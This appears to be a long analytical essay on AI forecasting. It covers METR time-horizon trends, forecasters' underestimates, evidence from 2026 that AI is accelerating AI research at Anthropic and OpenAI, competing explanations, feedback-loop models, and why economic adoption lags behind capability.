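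Ge and colleagues report that their two-part curve had a smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 204 against 340, and that a single S-curve had an error of only 27. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms, so a curve scores well mostly by passing close to the last few points. Missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by a tenth adds 190 to the squared error, whereas missing the original GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds only 29. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair and that their model has more parameters. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they do that convincingly.

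### What became of the plateau

METR's estimates cast doubt on the single S-curve almost immediately. The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, was in June 2025. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3 in April and 138 for GPT-5 in August, so the ceiling had to lie between roughly three and four and a half hours. In December 2025, two months before the paper's date, METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks. That estimate had a very wide interval, but later models removed most of the doubt. By April 2026 the best model could do three-hour tasks 80% of the time, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and a horizon at 50% reliability is always longer than one at 80%.

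The two-part curve allows for longer horizons. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, it would be a little over six hours by July 2026. By then the reasoning curve would be just past halfway and the base curve most of the way up, which by a rough calculation puts the plateau at around 13 to 15 hours. Models seem to have reached that range earlier than the curve predicts. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the new model's estimate was near that limit, it was well above both curves.

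The chart then stopped, two months before the forecasts were due to diverge. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) had explained that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, which left few that strong models would fail. METR's measure therefore cannot show whether its trend continued after July.

There is other strong evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Scores will level off soon, but only because the maximum is 100%. Ge and colleagues could still reply that a third technology had arrived, since their forecast of a plateau assumed no further breakthrough. To make that forecast testable, they would have had to say beforehand what would count as a breakthrough.

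### Averaging two trends

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published a review of recent forecasts, including his own. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that repeated a question from the first to show whether panelists had changed their minds.

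| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most people did. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that those leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

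Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because nobody could be sure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. This choice is defensible because it limits the possible error. Over the sixteen months from August 2025 to the end of 2026, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows fivefold, and one that doubles every four months grows sixteenfold. A forecast of ninefold growth is wrong by less than a factor of two in either case.

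Ninefold growth was never likely. When two trends are plausible, a single number between them hides the disagreement, and a narrow range around it may exclude both. It would have been better to state both forecasts with a probability for each, and to revise the probabilities as results arrived. It would soon have been possible to tell the trends apart, since after eight months the slow one gives 2.2-fold growth and the fast one fourfold. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

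Ajeya Cotra, who had made the biological anchors forecast, had the same problem around the start of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how she made her forecast. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. METR's doubling time since 2023 would have given about 45 hours, and its doubling time since 2024 about 120. METR didn't publish those rates until the end of January, but even so, Cotra's median barely departed from the long-run trend.

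Todd also used the wrong scale. He treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, when the equivalent step is from 10% to 20%. A better scale is odds, p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% between late 2024 and the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by 34. Another year of growth at that rate would give 96% by the end of 2026 and about 90% by September, close to the actual 94%. But this calculation treats o3's sudden jump as part of the trend. Measuring growth from o3's 24% instead gives only 60% for the end of 2026. Using odds would have improved the forecast a great deal, but a forecaster would still have had to decide how much of the gain was a jump.

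Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too sweeping for forecasts of a year or less. When Epoch AI scored the survey by Dean and Lifland, the median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Todd's own forecast was lower, even though he made it eight months later and for a date a year further away. The survey respondents were forecasting a year that began after o3 was announced, and they seem to have taken o3 seriously.

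### The mathematics nobody expected

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review concerns open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years early, though formal validation could take several years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports AI-generated work on four of the Millennium problems within about a month.

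Other groups expected a solution sooner, though still years after 2026. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from just 17 forecasters. This question is stricter, because the AI must work alone and a journal must publish the proof. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

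Researchers' median forecasts were never very stable. In the 2023 edition of the same survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 edition. A median that moves that far in one year is not a very reliable reference point, and the 2054 estimate probably deserved error bars of several decades.

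Forecasters also had no trend to extend, because a Millennium problem is either solved or not. The record would have stayed at zero until the first solution, much as an all-or-nothing test hides improvement in the individual steps. FrontierMath was the obvious substitute, but its problems have known answers, and Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having a new idea.

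Some gap does exist. Besides its ordinary problems, FrontierMath has a set of problems that no mathematician had solved. *Calabi-Yau at 50*, an essay on mathematical discovery, reports that ten of the 49 had been solved as of autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

| Importance of the open problem | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
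| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) concludes from scores on FrontierMath's hardest ordinary problems that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. The rate is 20% on the collection of open problems, which were chosen because experts had failed to solve them. One of the ten solutions is a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23, which mathematicians had sought for a very long time. The more important problems do not seem to have been much harder for AI than the minor ones, but this could easily be chance, since AI solved only one problem in each of the two most important categories.

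## The acceleration of 2026 and its rival explanations

In November 2026, two sets of internal figures suggested that AI progress had sped up again since the break of 2024. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and OpenAI published pretraining losses that had been falling about seven times faster since February. Many forecasters concluded that AI had started to speed up AI research. If so, this effect will grow as the models improve, and forecasts that extend any earlier rate will be too low. But less dramatic causes could also have produced these figures.

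### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October, interviewing researchers and examining unpublished benchmark scores and training records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

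The main public evidence of the acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

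The fit depends on few models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart, in which the new slope is about 29 points a year and the old one must have been about 15. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. Each is probably a version of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart, so the two add little independent evidence.

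The later unreleased models are more useful because they help to separate a jump from a change in slope. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better than the models before it. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at the old speed. The newer internal models score too high to fit that explanation. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a new slope, the slope after Mythos was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one.

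Outsiders can check very little beyond this chart. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. The case for a doubling may therefore be stronger than it appears from the public chart, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

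METR's estimate of the cause is even harder to check. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. Two of the eleven whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor, and another preferred an explanation that readers can identify only as a "non-AI factor".

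Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, so it matters whether the speed-up is slightly under or slightly over two. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

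### OpenAI's pretraining losses

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

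METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted pretraining loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, so the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at first and then by about 17% a year.

OpenAI's data cover only thirteen models, and the ratio between the two slopes ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines. The slow period's rate of 0.022 a year also averages a large early drop with a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

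Some of the pattern could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected this, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. The change could not have caused the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

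### Why loss broke trend and the capability indices did not

Loss doesn't capture most of what reasoning training adds. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and explained what such curves miss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

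| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

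In 2026 the problem was the reverse, because OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the broader capability indices did not break from theirs. Epoch AI's index shows no break in early 2026. Neither does the METR Capability Index (MCI), which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) uses for public models. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a drop of 0.028 in loss. At that rate, the old fall in loss of 0.022 a year would add about 8 points a year, and the new fall of 0.156 about 56. A single pair of models cannot establish the rate, but a rise anywhere near 56 points a year should have been obvious.

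Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered on 5 December. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark the model can write a long answer, and some models use that length better than others. OpenAI's models have relied on these two abilities to different degrees over time. If they gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, their benchmark scores could have risen fairly steadily throughout.

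This would be a small example of separate S-curves adding up to a smooth envelope. It also requires that one kind of gain happened to slow at about the time the other sped up. That coincidence is easier to believe if OpenAI moved people and computing power from one kind of work to the other. The METR researchers presented the idea only as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than METR's reports.

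Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measure loss on different code, so only the slopes are comparable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, notes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and a sharp drop in loss for the last. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), that model scored 186.3 on AECI, against 179.4 for the best public model. Its score is slightly above the 185 projected for mid-November, in a reply there, from the pace of Anthropic's two previous Opus releases, so the faster trend has held so far.

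### Three explanations

If AI is speeding up AI research, both curves have the same cause. Models write code, run experiments and help choose new ones, so each better model would bring the next one sooner. As recently as the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

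Some of the work behind pretraining looks suitable for automation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the model designs and text collections published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many such improvements in text by trial and error. But the supply of text could run short, and choices about text may matter less for very large models.

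OpenAI's records offer some evidence against the explanation. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads them as showing that researchers' use of AI had increased about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models were good enough that, if AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, a similar speedup should have appeared at OpenAI. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a shortage of computing power would also limit the number of experiments, and AI could still help researchers choose better ones.

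The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposed that each company had a single speed-up, from large-scale reasoning training, but at different dates. On this account, the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models, which then dominated the record. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The record is not now rising about four times as fast as before 2024, which it should be if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first.

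This explains the timing and agrees with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, but Kaplan's figures count against it. Reasoning training barely changes the loss, so it cannot explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, if it did. Anthropic also seems to have been getting large gains from such training well before its break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had eight months earlier, with no real change in loss. That is 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI found for record-setting reasoning models. Anthropic was therefore improving about as fast before its break as OpenAI did during its fast period.

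A third explanation concerns only OpenAI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, once OpenAI could scale up pretraining again, it could also use computing power that it had previously been unable to put into it. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks it is the "null hypothesis to beat".

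The size of the fall in loss since GPT-4 supports gw. By the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the computation. Over roughly three and a half years, that is less than a threefold increase a year, well below the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computation found in the review of Cotra's biological anchors. The comparison is rough because the law came from ordinary text, not code. Even so, the total progress looks unremarkable, though its concentration in 2026 still needs explaining.

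| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Both companies' curves | The pace keeps rising as models improve |
| Each company had one speed-up from reasoning training | Anthropic's capability scores | Anthropic's new pace holds but does not rise again |
| OpenAI released delayed pretraining gains | OpenAI's loss | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the backlog is gone |

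The last two explanations could both be true. Together they would account for most of the public evidence without any contribution from AI, but not for the faster fall in Anthropic's loss.

The predictions will soon diverge. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five or six months at the new rate, but in about twenty months at the average rate since GPT-4. OpenAI's newest internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, already has a lower loss than the public models, so the backlog had not run out by November.

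If Anthropic's score kept rising by 29 points a year from its November level of 186.3, it would reach about 201 by May 2027. A return to the old rate would bring it to 194, and a second doubling of the rate would bring it to 215. A score near 201 would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, but it would also fit AI giving a constant amount of help. Scores may also become less informative as models approach the maximum on more of the benchmarks.

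### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR but had not taken part in its Anthropic study, thought the result was more important than it sounded. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that AI must have sped up the researchers' work about tenfold to double the pace of progress.

Let h be the yearly growth in effective computation that comes from larger training runs and s the growth that comes from better software, both in logarithms. If h stays the same, doubling the total requires software to improve k times as fast, where

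h + ks = 2(h + s), so k = 2 + h/s

k is 3 if the two sources contribute equally, and 2.5 if computation contributes half as much as software. Cotra puts k between 2.5 and 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important:

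software progress = √(labour × computation for experiments)

If the compute available for experiments stays the same, the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. In the past, hiring and extra computing power roughly made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. After several months at double speed, new ideas are harder to find than they would have been, and hiring has not grown twice as fast to match. AI's contribution must therefore keep increasing to hold the new pace, and Cotra guesses that it is now around tenfold. She compares this to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

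Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal emoji polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It is easier for people to judge how quickly they wrote the code for an experiment than whether the experiment was worth running.

Cotra's calculation estimates how much AI would have to do to double progress, but it can't show that AI did so, because it assumes that AI doubled progress. It also magnifies errors in METR's estimate. If computation and software contribute equally, a 1.3-fold speed-up would need only 2.6 times the labour, and a threefold speed-up would need 25 times, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. All of these speed-ups lie within the range that METR considered unsurprising.

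The more important part of the argument is that better models should speed up the researchers further, which would produce still better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this continues to compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### How strong the loop has to be

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about technology, argued against such an explosion in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), six weeks before METR's study appeared. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he reads the data as showing that this feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

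A simple model, which is not Naam's own, helps to show what is at stake. Suppose capability would grow by g₀ a year without any help from AI, and each point of growth enables AI to add another r points. Total growth is then

g = g₀ + rg, so g = g₀/(1 − r)

| Strength of the loop, r | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 or more | No steady pace: growth runs away |

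If the loop has to be five to ten times stronger to reach r = 1, r is now 0.1 to 0.2, and AI should be raising the pace by about 11 to 25%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's figures imply a larger one. AI's share of the increase, four-fifths of an extra 0.9, is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That requires an r of about 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's figure but well short of 1. METR could therefore be right about the doubling and Naam right that no explosion will follow.

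Naam's main reason is that progress keeps getting harder. He argues that developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace, and may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He also doubts that benchmark gains carry over fully to real research. Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find, but argues that if Anthropic has sustained twice the old pace despite this, its AI must already be contributing an enormous amount. They disagree about whether AI's contribution will grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

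Naam had also argued that nobody was seeing signs of acceleration. METR's study considerably weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. Naam had said that better data were needed and that he might be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

### A model that expected acceleration

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for a scenario called AI 2027, had a forecasting model with this feedback built in. Yet Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to an AI-driven pace of at least 1.7 times the old one in November 2026. They now infer a pace of 1.7 times from METR's study, which puts the real world about five months ahead of their scenario.

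The forecasters changed their predictions a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

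Such a large change needs strong evidence. A prior of 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against, so the evidence has to favour the faster pace by 24 to 1 to make it an even bet. METR's public chart, which is also consistent with a speed-up as low as 1.1, provides much weaker evidence than that. Lifland and colleagues must therefore have trusted METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, lost confidence in their model, or both. They say the model was probably wrong and suggest reasons, but reach no firm conclusions.

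One of their new forecasts kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a risky way to repair a model, because the few remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons and be wrong about everything afterwards. A simpler method, extending the recent pace in a straight line with no further acceleration, gave dates between July and September 2027. Extending the staff's own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. So the early date does not depend entirely on feedback, but nearly all of the forecast depends on the recent pace being real.

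### A break in the trend or a stronger version of it

Extending Anthropic's earlier trend of 15 points a year would have given too low a forecast for 2026, so there was a break in the trend by that test, whatever caused it. But if AI caused the acceleration, the break fits the discontinuity view poorly. That view expects the rate to change when the methods change, whereas here the core technique would have stayed the same while AI took over some of the work of improving it.

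Feedback of this kind is also much older than language models. As Kurzweil pointed out, engineers have long used computers to design better ones. In the simple model above, r was probably never zero. While r was small, progress followed a nearly straight line, and a forecaster could ignore the feedback. If r has now grown to 0.4, the line bends, but the mechanism is not new. The continuity view can account for the bend if it extrapolates the causes of progress rather than the line itself.

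That version of the view is harder to use than it sounds. The AI Futures forecasters had the right kind of mechanism but, if METR is right, greatly underestimated how strong it would be by November. The strength of the loop is also hard to extrapolate directly. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 1.2 in May 2026. In the simple model, r would then have risen from 0.17 to 0.41 in six months, and a straight line through those points reaches 1 in early 2028. But both points are very uncertain, and there are only two of them, as many as a forecaster had in December 2024 with o1-mini and o1.

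## Why economic effects lag behind capability

AI models may be improving much faster than a year ago, but most companies that use them can't yet identify any resulting change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Economists had a similar puzzle in the 1980s, when computers seemed to be everywhere but had no visible effect on productivity figures. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation based on the electrification of factories.

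### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Public power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Builders therefore packed the machines close together, often on several floors. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and few owners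 would abandon one that still worked.

American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Electricity was also expensive at first, so some of the forty-year delay was spent waiting for the technology to improve.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that official statistics make this kind of delay look worse than it is. Firms that adopt a new technology spend heavily on redesigning work, training staff and organising data, but national accounts mostly treat these investments as running costs.

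Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the firm around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even if the reorganisation is worth the time. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and produce 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, and the statistics show no investment that could explain the gain. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9%.

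Optimists can easily use the J-curve to explain disappointing productivity figures, but those figures are equally consistent with a technology that doesn't work. To test the J-curve, somebody has to measure the hidden investment or predict when the upturn will come.

### When capability doubles and adoption does not

A simple example shows how much slow adoption matters. Suppose capability doubles every year, and each doubling allows a firm that uses the technology to produce 1% more. The share of firms using it after t years is

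A(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(t − 8)))

which is an S-curve that starts at about 2% and reaches half in year 8. The gain to the whole economy is this share multiplied by the gain to each user.

| Year | Capability | Gain to a user | Share of firms using it | Gain to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 4% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 256 | 8% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12% | 88% | 10.6% |
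| 16 | 65,536 | 16% | 98% | 15.7% |

A forecaster who assumes that every firm will adopt at once expects a gain of 4% in year 4, about eight times the actual 0.5%. Another, who extends the actual 0.5% in a straight line, expects about 2% in year 16, which is about eight times too low. Both halves of Amara's law follow from the same curve. Digitopoly similarly attributes both errors to thinking about the technology and forgetting the economy it has to enter.

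Now suppose capability starts doubling every six months after year 4. By year 6 the gain to the economy is 2.2% instead of 1.6%. That difference would be hard to spot in national statistics, so the trend in economic effects can look smooth even when capability has clearly broken from its own trend. But the example assumes that users gain a fixed amount from each doubling. If their gains rose in proportion to capability, the effects would arrive much sooner.

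### AI as a normal technology

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan first set out a general view of AI based on this kind of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that several things limit how quickly a new capability affects the economy. Companies have to build products around it, change how their staff work, and deal with regulation, and none of these steps gets much quicker when the models improve. This is a continuity view about effects, because they expect AI to spread through the economy at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, whatever happens to the benchmark trend.

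They don't apply the argument to misuse, since a criminal can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to reorganise.

One objection is that software spreads faster than machinery. People can try a language model in a web browser, and using one doesn't require tearing down a building. American adoption figures support this. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods and services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Census Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On the new question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for November 2025 and 24.6% for early October 2026.

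The levels of the two series aren't comparable, but their growth rates can be compared using odds, the ratio of users to non-users. On both questions the odds rose by about 65% a year, the same rate as in the example above. At that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2028. The odds for electric motors rose by about 16% a year as motors went from 5% to 50% of factory power in twenty years. This comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it would on an equivalent measure, because a firm counts as a user if anyone there used AI for work in the last two weeks, whereas the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied.

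Regulation also seems to slow adoption less than one might expect. Health care is among the most heavily regulated parts of the economy, but 27.6% of its businesses used AI by October, slightly more than the average. (They may be using it mainly for paperwork.)

A harder objection is that AI may do some of its own integration. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and fix what breaks. The best evidence comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, but was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices by mid-August. Agents had become so good at fixing problems with internal systems that one support team stopped holding its help sessions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish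 nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at $2,400 a day. It also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although that measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Adoption in these companies took months rather than decades. But their staff are experts in the technology and need no outside approval to use it, so their pace is roughly an upper limit for adoption elsewhere. Demonstrations of agents working alone can also hide human effort. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google didn't say how many attempts it had taken to write. But they agreed that agents could now work on some tasks for very long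 periods without getting stuck. The second objection is therefore more serious for their view, because it would remove a speed limit instead of raising it.

### Counting the users

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in late 2026 range from a quarter to nine in ten. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that the main sources measure different things. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, looks at what its customers buy. The consulting firm McKinsey asks people about their organisations, and the polling firm Gallup surveys individual workers.

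| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 American businesses | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
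| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% |
| Gallup | American employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |

Firm size explains part of the spread. The Census sample contains many very small businesses, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Census results by size and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI. His chart updated one from September 2025 that had appeared to show adoption slowing among large companies. A year later, adoption was rising steadily in every size group.

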